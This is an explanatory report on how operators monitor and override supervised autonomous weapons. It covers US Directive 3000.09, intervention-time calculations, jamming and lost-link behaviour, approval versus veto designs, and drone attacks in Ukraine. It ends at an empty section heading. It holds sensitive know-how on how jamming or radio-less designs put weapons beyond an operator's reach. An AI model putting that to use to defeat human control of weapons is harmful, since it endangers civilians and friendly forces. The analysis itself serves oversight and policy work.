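# Operator monitoring of autonomous weapons during deployment

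## What a supervised autonomous weapon is and what its operator must be able to do

An autonomous weapon can, once switched on, pick out targets and attack them with no further action by its operator. Navies and armies have used such weapons for decades, chiefly guns and missile batteries that shoot down incoming missiles too fast for a crew to aim at by hand. Many are supervised, meaning that an operator can watch the weapon while it is active and override it. Newer armed drones carry software that recognises vehicles and other targets, and some can finish an attack after losing contact with their crew. The practical problem with all of these weapons is that a person has to notice when the weapon is about to attack the wrong thing and stop it before it does.

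Here, an engagement is one attack on one target, from selection to impact. A wrong engagement is an attack on a target that the operator or commander did not intend to attack or could not lawfully attack.

One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy has mounted on its warships since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. Its radar searches the sky around the ship, and its computer uses each object's range, speed and course to determine whether it is a threat. In automatic mode, the gun then aims and fires without a further order. In manual mode, it tracks the target but fires only if a crew member orders it to. In both modes, someone at a console can make it hold fire.

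### Autonomous, semi-autonomous, supervised

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive categorizes weapons by who picks the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though it may do nearly everything else, including searching, tracking, timing the shot and homing in. A target group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a given model. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. A supervised weapon (the department's term is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system") is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

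The directive's glossary lists supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, not as a midpoint between human control and none. A supervised weapon selects and attacks targets without waiting for approval, but an operator can intervene to stop it. If that operator falls asleep, the attack goes ahead, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon whose operator falls asleep attacks no new targets.

Much of the public debate uses other terms, which describe a person's place in a loop where the weapon senses, decides and acts. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person has chosen or approved it. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person steps in. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" roughly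 matches the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" comes closest to the supervised one. The first match is inexact because a missile that homes in on a target its crew chose before launch is semi-autonomous, even though the crew may have no influence over it after launch.

The labels also describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. When a Phalanx is in manual mode, a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop. If the console then fails or the crew member walks away from it, the human is out of the loop, though the gun is the same. Just Security gives a newer example, the Altius drone from the US company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision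 on whether to attack a possible target the drone has identified, so it is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon.

From this the article concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. That is right about what happens in the field, but the Department of Defense applies a stricter test when it decides which weapons need special review. It counts a weapon as autonomous if any of its modes is meant to work autonomously, even if the weapon also has a semi-autonomous mode. The stricter test suits the design of a monitoring process, because a crew under pressure can change modes quickly and the process has to work in the most autonomous mode the crew might select.

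Some weapons allow no supervision. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that flies over an area searching for a target to dive onto). According to Just Security, which draws on Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U can operate where jamming has cut off radio control and can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets there without an operator. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters, arguably did the same in the early 1990s.

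Other cases are harder to classify. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The attack is semi-autonomous because a person chose a specific target group. But the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Someone watching the swarm would be useful here, because the situation changed after a person made a sound choice.

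### An engagement from detection to impact

"The operator can intervene" means little until one knows at which point. The table follows a Phalanx in automatic mode.

| Stage | What the gun does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Begins to search, in the mode and within the limits the crew has entered | Choose the mode, the sector and the moment, or leave the gun off |
| Detection | Picks up an object on radar | Start checking what the object might be |
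| Tracking and classification | Measures range, speed and course and compares them with its criteria for a threat | Compare the track with flight plans, radio calls and transponder replies |
| Selection | Picks the track to attack first | Order the gun to hold fire, or switch it to manual |
| Firing | Aims, fires and corrects its aim as the radar follows both bullets and target | Order it to cease fire |
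| Flight and impact | Nothing more: the bullets hit or miss | Nothing |
| Assessment | Checks whether the object still poses a threat and, if so, fires again | Prevent the next burst |

The crew has the most influence on this engagement before there is any target, when it decides whether to switch the gun on, in which mode and over which arc of sky. After that, the operator can only make corrections, and the useful ones are mostly in the middle rows. At detection the operator knows too little to object, and after the trigger can only limit the damage. The operator can contribute most at classification, because the computer works from a handful of measurements. A friendly aircraft flying fast towards the ship can look like a threat on those measurements alone, but an officer who knows the flight schedule would recognise it.

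The intervention window is the time between the first moment an operator could recognise a wrong engagement and the last moment at which it can be stopped. When it opens depends on the information available to the operator, and when it closes depends on the weapon's machinery. For a gun, the window closes when the rounds leave the barrel, allowing for the rest of the burst. With a slower weapon, the window can stay open much longer. Just Security reports that crews flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, by remote control for most of the flight and had to give up control only at the final dive. The statement "a human can override it" may therefore mean that the operator has only a few seconds to intervene, or most of a flight.

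### The operator as supervisor

Operators of automatic machinery outside the military have long had the same job. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied it from the 1960s onwards and called it supervisory control. The early work concerned remote manipulators, which were slow and clumsy to steer directly because of the signal delay. It worked better for a person to give the machine a goal, let its computer run the fast cycle of sensing and acting, and check the result from time to time. In *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which fit the Phalanx well.

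1. **Plan.** Before the ship enters dangerous water, the commander decides what the gun is for: which threats, in which directions, at what risk to friendly aircraft.
2. **Instruct.** The crew turns that plan into settings the gun's computer can use. Sheridan's own word was "teach".
3. **Monitor.** The operator follows what the gun is doing and compares it with the plan.
4. **Intervene.** The operator changes what the gun is doing, by holding fire, switching to manual, entering new settings or turning it off.
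5. **Learn.** The crew goes over what happened and plans better next time.

Sheridan drew these functions as nested loops. Monitoring repeats from moment to moment. Intervention leads back to instruction, since stopping a machine usually means telling it to do something else. Learning leads back to planning, over days or months. This nesting matters when adding monitoring to an existing weapon, because operators monitor by comparing what the weapon does with what it was meant to do. Operators who had no part in the plan and do not know which settings the previous watch entered may be unable to tell a right engagement from a wrong one, even with a flawless display.

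Monitoring and intervention are separate abilities, though people often treat them as one. If a ship's autonomous gun is tracking a friendly helicopter, the operator might see this clearly but find that the hold-fire switch does not work, which is a failure of intervention. An operator on another ship might have a working switch but no reason to press it, because the display shows the helicopter as a missile, which is a failure of monitoring. These failures need separate fixes, to the switch on the first ship and to the display on the second.

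An operator can therefore prevent a wrong engagement only if all of the following conditions are met. The operator has to know what the commander wanted, see which object the weapon is about to attack, and recognise that the two do not match. The operator also needs the authority to stop the weapon without asking someone else, or at least a superior who answers quickly. Then the order has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to carry it out while there is still time to prevent the attack.

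"Operator monitoring" can mean that the operator watches the weapon or that a device watches the operator, as cameras in some cars check whether the driver's eyes are on the road. The first meaning is the main subject here, and the second comes up as one possible remedy for lapses of attention. The Department of Defense uses "monitoring" in a third sense when it requires a "monitoring regime" for certain weapons before they enter service. This means tracking changes in a weapon's environment, data and use over its service life, which is a job for a programme office, not the person at the console.

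### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version that replaced it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not mines or cyber weapons, and deals with the operator's console in one short passage.

The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can make informed decisions about attacks. For instance, the interface might clearly show which actions the operators must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide trained operators with clear procedures for switching system functions on and off.

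These requirements are sensible but demand little. A Phalanx console that read "automatic mode, radar working, gun loaded" would report the weapon's status, but the operator could still have no idea what the gun was about to shoot at. Another clause goes further by requiring technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain, but designers need to provide these only to an "appropriate" degree. The department sets no minimum time for an operator to react, no maximum number of weapons one person may watch, and no minimum share of wrong engagements that operators must catch.

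The directive's definition of a supervised weapon requires more than the passage on interfaces does. The operator must be able to terminate engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including when the weapon has failed. A stop button that works, but always a second too late, would satisfy a checklist of controls but not the definition. But "unacceptable levels of damage" allows for some damage, so a weapon might meet the definition even if its operator could prevent only the second wrong engagement and never the first. The directive does not specify who decides what damage is acceptable, or by what measure.

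A separate rule puts part of the burden on the weapon. Weapons must complete their engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must, in the words of the Department of Defense, "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This turns the usual arrangement round: the operator no longer has to spot the problem, because the weapon stops or asks. (Asking presupposes a working radio link, and the department counts degraded communications among the causes of failure.)

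This rule catches only some wrong engagements. A weapon can measure time and position, so it can detect that its permitted hour has run out or that a target has left the permitted area. It cannot so easily detect that it has mistaken a helicopter for a missile, because a computer able to detect that error would have identified the target correctly. The operator must find wrong engagements that happen within the permitted time and area.

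### No human in the loop required

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. The phrase "appropriate levels" has no formal definition. Just Security notes that the standard does not oblige operators to control a weapon constantly, and that the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. A commander who studies an area, concludes that only enemy vehicles are there and sends in an autonomous weapon for one hour has exercised judgment, but whether the level of judgment was appropriate depends on the case.

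The directive does not strictly require a human *on* the loop either. An autonomous weapon that no operator can override may still enter service if three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Just Security says that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and that no reports suggest otherwise. The directive does not ban such weapons, so if this is right, the reason is that none has passed the review, or none that the public knows of. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has shared little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders can hardly check.

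The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons from the senior review when they attack materiel (objects, as opposed to people) to defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption covers defence against attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers. A Phalanx guarding its own ship fits this description. Exempt weapons must still meet the general rules on testing and interfaces, and officials must document why the exemption applies. However, the exemption gives programmes a reason to describe their weapons as supervised. Urgent or overwhelming attacks also leave an operator the least time to supervise, so an untested claim that someone can intervene does the most harm in these cases.

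### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Secretary of War (the Department of Defense is now also called the Department of War) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

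The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The government had still not published a new version in late September, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays the Washington Post. The department may have an unpublished revision, but based on the public record, the 2023 text still appears to be current in early December 2026.

The update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This matches Sheridan's monitoring and intervention almost word for word, so a revision is unlikely to drop both. The definition does not specify who must do the monitoring, so either a sailor at a console or a computer program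 that watched the weapon and shut it down would meet it.

### Congress

Congress has been moving towards writing parts of the directive into law. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 already covers notification of waivers under the directive (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). In June 2026 several senators introduced bills that went further. Mark Kelly's bill would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers design and safety requirements.

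The proposal that got furthest came from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft, as described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements intended to make it more specific. Systems would have to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The department would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

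This would be a real change for operators. Under the 2023 directive, some autonomous weapons are supervised, and supervision exempts some of those from a review. Under the committee's text, as the Arms Control Association describes it, every covered system would have to allow for supervision. The text would also require monitoring data, whereas the directive requires only feedback on "system status". The records and the repository would support learning, the last of Sheridan's functions, which the directive's interface rules do not cover. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft is not a limit on autonomous weapons as such. Enforcement would depend heavily on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

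Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision in the House of Representatives' draft that would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions to use force. It would cover software that proposes targets to a headquarters well before any weapon is active.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called for robust guardrails in the final version. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had drawn up from the House and Senate bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on operational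 autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones. The Senate committee's rules on supervision will bind the department only if they remain in the act that both chambers pass and the president signs.

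## How much time the operator has to intervene

An operator can stop a wrong engagement only if the whole response, from noticing that something is off to the weapon breaking away, fits inside the intervention window. The response has five parts. The operator notices a change, understands what the weapon is about to attack and decides to stop it. The order then travels to the weapon, and the weapon acts on it. The condition is:

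notice + understand + decide + transmit + weapon's reaction < intervention window

The last two parts often take only half a second, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise a half-second abort. The first three happen in the operator's head and usually take longer. They also vary a great deal between people and from day to day, so a single "reaction time" is a poor basis for a design.

### A worked example

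The figures in this example are assumed. A loitering munition dives at its target for 20 seconds. It can break off until 3 seconds before impact, after which it has no room to pull up. If the operator can see from the start of the dive that the target is wrong, the operator has 20 − 3 = 17 seconds to abort the attack.

The operator's median response time, including transmission and the munition's reaction, is 13 seconds, four seconds less than the 17-second deadline. Response times vary, however, so some interventions arrive too late. Suppose response times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. This shape suits reaction times, which cannot be negative and are occasionally very long. With a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of responses take between 9 and 19 seconds. The deadline is then ln(17/13) / 0.4 = 0.67 standard deviations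 above the median, and about 75% of interventions arrive in time.

If the video reaches the operator 5 seconds late, the munition is 5 seconds into its dive when the operator sees the dive begin, and only 12 seconds remain. The deadline is now below the median, at ln(12/13) / 0.4 = −0.2 standard deviations, so about 42% of interventions arrive in time. A delay that takes up less than a third of the window therefore prevents nearly half of the interventions that would otherwise have succeeded.

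The average response in this example takes about 14 seconds. A specification that required only the average to fit the window would therefore pass a weapon whose operators are too late one time in four. For 95% of interventions to succeed, the window would have to be about 25 seconds. Training might make operators more consistent, but that helps only if the median response already fits the window. Halving the spread of response times raises the success rate from 75% to 91% without the video delay, but lowers it from 42% to 34% with the delay, because more responses then cluster just past the deadline.

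Two of the assumptions are generous. The first is that the operator can recognise the mistake as soon as the dive begins. If the camera doesn't show the vehicle clearly until 4 seconds into the dive, the window is 13 seconds and half of the interventions come too late, even with perfect video. The second is that the operator always responds eventually. Some operators will never notice the mistake, and testers have to count them separately in the full chain of probabilities.

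### A ship's gun and a ground sentry

Published figures usually give the Phalanx an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres. If its console shows a track from 5 kilometres out and the gun opens fire at 1.5, the operator has only the time the missile takes to fly 3.5 kilometres. The French Exocet missile flies at just under the speed of sound, roughly 300 metres per second, and covers that distance in less than 12 seconds. The makers of the Indian-Russian BrahMos advertise a speed of 2.8 times that of sound, or about 950 metres per second, which leaves less than 4 seconds.

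Those are the times for real missiles, which the crew wants the gun to shoot. In a wrong engagement, the time available depends on the speed of the object that the gun misidentifies as a missile. A friendly helicopter at 70 metres per second would take 50 seconds to cover the same distance, and a friendly jet at 250 metres per second would take 14. The gun identifies threats partly by speed, so it is more likely to misidentify faster aircraft, which also leave the operator less time to intervene.

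A sentry gun on land has far slower targets. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a Samsung sentry gun that finds targets by itself with motion detectors but does not fire by itself. According to press descriptions, it can spot people roughly 3 kilometres away. If a version of the gun could fire by itself and would do so once a person came within 1 kilometre, somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second would need about 24 minutes to cross the 2 kilometres in between. Even if the operator could not tell a farmer from an infiltrator for the first 20 minutes, about 4 minutes would remain to intervene.

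But the sentry gun's long window depends on how someone chose to configure it. If the gun is allowed to fire at the first detection, the operator has almost no time to intervene, however slowly people walk. A ship's crew has much less freedom to extend the window, because waiting longer may mean losing the ship.

### Delay, jamming and loss of the link

A Phalanx operator sits at a console wired to the gun. When a weapon is out of sight, the video and the operator's orders usually travel by radio, and delays in both directions reduce the time to intervene. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes about a quarter of a second each way. Low-orbit satellites reduce this delay to a small fraction, but compressing the video and passing it through several relays can add far more delay than the distance does.

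A delayed image also looks the same as a current one. Unless the display shows the age of each image, an operator may think a target is still 12 seconds from impact when it is 7.

Jamming means overwhelming a radio signal with noise at the receiver. The operator's station receives the video and the weapon receives the orders, so an enemy can jam one link without the other. A jammer near the target is close to the weapon's receiver and far from the operator's, so it may block an order to stop while the video keeps coming. The operator then sees a mistaken engagement but can't stop it. If the video fails first, the operator can still send an order but has no video on which to base it.

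Links also fail without enemy interference. The Hornet, a strike drone that Ukraine uses, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. The signal can vanish during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), which relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. If the munition in the worked example lost its link as it tipped into the dive, the operator could not use the 17-second window to intervene.

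The company that runs the network can also break the link. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, the military counterpart of Starlink, covered all Ukrainian-held territory and areas along the front. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed. Some of the affected crews were hunting Russian attack drones.

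Armies try to keep the link working in several ways. Moroziuk (2026) reports from Kyiv in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that Russia has put mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals for the others, into long-range attack drones that carry cameras. Russia and Ukraine also fly small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, though the cable adds weight and limits range. These links help operators steer a weapon more accurately, but they could also carry an order to abort.

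### What the weapon does when the link fails

Because any link can fail, someone has to decide in advance what the weapon will do without one. This is called its lost-link behaviour, and the main options have different drawbacks.

| Lost-link behaviour | Effect on a wrong engagement | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It goes ahead, and nobody can stop it | Little during the attack itself, but the commander cannot recall the weapon if friendly troops move in or a ceasefire begins |
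| Hold fire | The weapon starts no new attack | An enemy with a jammer can disarm the weapon, and a post that relies on it lies open |
| Return | The weapon leaves the area | The mission fails, the weapon needs fuel and navigation for the way back, and it may lead the enemy to its crew |
| Self-destruct | The attack ends, but the warhead or debris may fall on people below | Every lost link costs a weapon, so a jammer works as well as a missile |
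| Continue only against targets already chosen | No new mistakes, though one the operator has already made goes ahead | Targets that appear later escape, and so may a chosen target that drives out of view |

Designers can combine these responses. A munition might climb and circle for half a minute to regain contact, then fly home if it has enough fuel and otherwise destroy itself over empty ground. It might hold fire if it loses contact while searching for a target, but continue if it is already in its final dive, when changing course could be more dangerous. Operators need to know before launch what the weapon will do if it loses contact. If they wrongly believe that it has stopped its attack, they may send their own troops into its path.

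The first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, set a lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If communications degrade or fail, such a weapon must not select and attack targets or target groups that an authorised operator had not already selected. This rule matches the last row of the table. In the 2023 version, the same limit follows from the definitions. A weapon designed to select new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so the Department of Defense treats it as an autonomous weapon and requires the corresponding reviews.

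How much the software decides depends on how narrowly the operator chose the target. A lock on one particular truck leaves it little to decide, though it may lose the truck and lock onto the one beside it. A "target group" leaves it more to decide. In the example from Just Security, the tanks scattered before the swarm arrived. Drones that had lost contact with their brigade would have even more trouble sorting them out.

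Under the directive, a weapon must stop or ask its operator when it cannot stay within its limits. Firlej and Taeihagh, writing about the 2012 version, regard this rule as the point where the policy goes beyond control through design and testing and calls for direct control by a person. A weapon without a link to its operator can only stop, but inside its permitted area and time it could go on attacking with nobody watching. The directive also repeats the department's principle that people should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but without a link only the weapon's own software can do that.

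In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe three types of control. The first applies to the weapon itself, through limits on its targets and on when and where it operates, and through built-in fail-safes. The second applies to the surroundings, for instance using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The third is human supervision, with the power to intervene. Losing the communications link removes the third type, so a commander who expects jamming has to ensure before launch that the first two provide enough control.

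### A repeated "still authorised" signal

Jamming can block an operator's order to stop. A "still authorised" signal addresses this by making the weapon depend on continued permission to attack, much like the dead man's handle on a train. The operator's station sends a short coded message every second or so, and the weapon may attack only while the messages keep arriving. If they stop because the operator let go of a switch, the station lost power or an enemy jammed the radio, the weapon holds fire or follows whatever other lost-link behaviour its designers gave it.

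It is hard to decide how long a silence the weapon should tolerate before it stops. If one message is sent per second and one in ten is lost at random, a weapon that stops after three missed messages in a row has about a 24% chance of a false stop during a five-minute flight. Waiting for five missed messages cuts that chance to about 0.3%, but the weapon then takes up to five seconds to react to silence. In the worked example, an operator who relied on silence alone would lose those five seconds and be back at a 42% success rate. It makes sense to send an explicit abort, which works at once whenever the link does, and to keep silence as a backup. Real interference comes in bursts, so false stops would be more common than calculated here.

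The messages also need protection against forgery and replay, or an enemy could record a genuine one and resend it to keep a weapon active after its operator has stopped sending them. They also have to depend on a person's input, because a "still authorised" message that a computer sends automatically shows that the radio works but not that anyone is watching.

The military objection to this signal is serious. An enemy who knows that the weapon stops when it loses the signal can disarm it with a jammer, perhaps a cheap one, and will want to place jammers around the most valuable targets. Kyiv already uses jammers against the Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone. According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says one set of jammers keeps Shaheds from finding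 targets by satellite navigation and another counters those under radio control. A munition that needed a constant signal would probably fail there too.

Requiring a "still authorised" signal loses far fewer attacks to jamming when the weapon defends a fixed place or a ship, because a gun can receive the signal over a cable, where a distant jammer cannot reach it. For a munition deep in enemy territory, a military must either lose many attacks to jamming or give up the ability to stop a wrong one. A middle option is a limited permission that expires by the weapon's own clock, which neither the enemy nor the operator can end early.

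### Drones that attacked without an operator in Ukraine

Most of the "autonomous" drones in Ukraine still have a person choosing the target. With the common method, target lock, the operator marks an object on the video and the drone follows it to impact even if the link fails. 24 Канал reports that Ukrainian drones launched from lorries against Russian airbases in June 2025 similarly kept to their programmed routes after losing the signal and struck their assigned targets. The outlet also cites a defence ministry claim that software can do up to 95% of the work of intercepting an enemy drone once an operator has picked it. In these cases a person chose the target but could not necessarily call off the attack afterwards.

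Two cases reported in 2026 went further. In the earlier one, in 2024, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a mode that let them search for and attack targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist that there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video to watch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Crews later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

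The only evidence for this is the word of Kokhanovskyy, who is from the industry that supplies such drones. However, he was admitting to a breach of Ukraine's own ban on fully autonomous final targeting of people. Officials at the same press event said the government was discussing a looser rule with companies. New Scientist described the mission as a one-off test.

The other case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, and the other accounts draw on it, so they count as one source. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists reasons to believe that no operator was in contact with the drone. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an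 operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, with terrain images for navigation and code indicating which objects the drones should recognise and attack.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators chose which petrol station to send the drone to, and its software was to pick the final target there, reportedly propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up nearby before reaching the tanks.

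The main weakness is that the findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The reporters saw wreckage from two other drones and photographed the computers, which Nvidia identified as its own from the pictures, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The strongest evidence is the absence of antennas, which does not depend on anyone's reading of the code and means that an operator could not send the drone a command to abort.

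It is less clear that the drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive. Its operators chose one petrol station, and the tanks there were arguably a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) disagrees in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, arguing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The classification hardly matters for monitoring, because nobody could have stopped this drone after launch.

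It is unclear whether an operator would have saved the three people. A pilot with live video might have steered around the building, or seen people sheltering and called off the attack. But the petrol station was the intended target, and the same pilot might have hit the tanks and killed more people. Monitoring can correct a weapon that departs from its commander's intention, but it helps much less when the intended attack is itself the problem.

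It is less clear whether the drones that hit Kyiv on 2 December 2026, killing at least nine people, chose their own targets. UNITED24 Media reports Beskrestnov as saying that, because of the jamming, Russia now shells the city practically "at random" with Shaheds that guide themselves. "Guide themselves" may mean only that the drones navigate without satellites. According to a later issue of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can do this, and *some* designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator.

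In the 2024 test and at Zaporizhzhia, the operator could not intervene after launch, however long the flight lasted, because no order could reach the drone. Jamming gives both armies a reason to build more weapons like this. A drone without a radio has no link to jam and emits no signal that a defender could detect, so the advantage of leaving the operator out grows as jammers improve.

It also becomes harder to learn from mistakes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that after such a mission it may be impossible to verify what the drones saw or targeted. The Ukrainian crews flew over the area afterwards and counted what they had hit, but they couldn't determine from this what the drones had looked at and passed over. At Zaporizhzhia the record survived on an unencrypted computer, but it was the opposing side that read it.

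## Approval, veto, abort and limited permission

A designer who knows how many seconds the operator has must still decide what the weapon does if the operator doesn't respond. Under approval, the weapon attacks only if the operator says yes. Under veto, it attacks unless the operator says no within a set time, so silence permits an attack. On the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. The two can look almost the same on a screen, with a picture of a target, a description and a button. But operators stay silent for many reasons, few of them related to the target.

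### Approval

A weapon that requires approval sends the operator a request when it finds a possible target. A useful request contains a current image, the target's position, the software's classification of it and how long the target will stay within reach. The weapon tracks the target while it waits, and attacks if the operator approves. If the operator refuses or doesn't answer, the request lapses and the weapon resumes searching.

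A weapon that must wait for approval may lose the chance to hit its target. A lorry may drive into a tunnel while the operator is answering a radio call, and a crew with 4 seconds to stop a fast missile could lose its ship before approving the request.

Approval also fails when the operator says yes to everything. Requiring it protects against an absent operator, but much less against one who approves strikes without thinking. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgment, if any. An operator who has seen 200 correct requests in a row may well approve the next one by reflex.

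An approval can also become outdated before the weapon reaches its target. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a lorry at an empty crossroads, and the weapon needs 90 seconds to get there. By then a bus may have stopped beside the lorry. An approval should therefore cover only one target and expire after a short time, so that a delayed weapon has to send a new request with a new image.

### Veto

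Under veto, the weapon sends a notice with a countdown and attacks when the countdown reaches zero unless the operator cancels. Operators act less often because they respond only to the attacks they want to stop, but they still have to check every notice before its countdown ends.

An operator's silence can mean that they agree with the attack, are still deciding, have not looked at the notice or never received it, and the weapon cannot distinguish between these cases. Designers can remove some of this ambiguity. The weapon can start its countdown only after the operator's station confirms that the notice is on the screen, which deals with lost messages. A "wait" button can let an operator who needs more time stop the clock. The software can also limit each operator to one countdown at a time. Even then, the weapon would treat silence as consent if the notice appeared on a screen with no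 one in front of it.

### Ten seconds of distraction

Suppose a weapon has picked a wrong target, and the operator turns away to deal with a radio call just as the message appears, then looks back ten seconds later. The table gives the share of wrong attacks that the operator vetoes in time. It uses the response times assumed for the loitering munition in the previous section, with a median of 13 seconds and the same spread.

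| Time allowed for the veto | Operator watching throughout | Operator distracted for the first ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 64% | 1% |
| 30 seconds | 98% | 86% |
| 60 seconds | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Distraction makes the veto almost worthless with a 15-second countdown but hardly matters with a one-minute countdown. If the weapon needs approval instead, a wrong attack happens in these cases only if the operator actively approves it. However, the operator then responds in time to requests to attack the right targets at the same percentages. If requests lapse after 15 seconds, a distracted operator answers only 1% of them in time, so the weapon attacks almost none of the right targets.

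Whether approval or veto does less harm depends on how bad each error is and how often the weapon proposes a wrong target. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the operator fails to answer one in ten, whether right or wrong. The unanswered proposals then include 98 right ones, which approval blocks, and 2 wrong ones, which veto lets through. If the operator's actual answers are always correct, veto does less harm only when a wrong attack is less than 49 times as bad as a missed one.

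That ratio does not depend on how distracted the operator is, because an operator who misses twice as many proposals doubles both kinds of loss. It does depend heavily on the weapon's error rate. If 20% of the proposals are wrong, the ratio drops from 49 to 4. If a ship's gun fails to fire at a real missile, the crew may die, so a navy can reasonably choose veto for the gun. A munition that misses a lorry can usually look for it again the next day, so the case for approval is much stronger.

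### The MIT experiment with four armed drones

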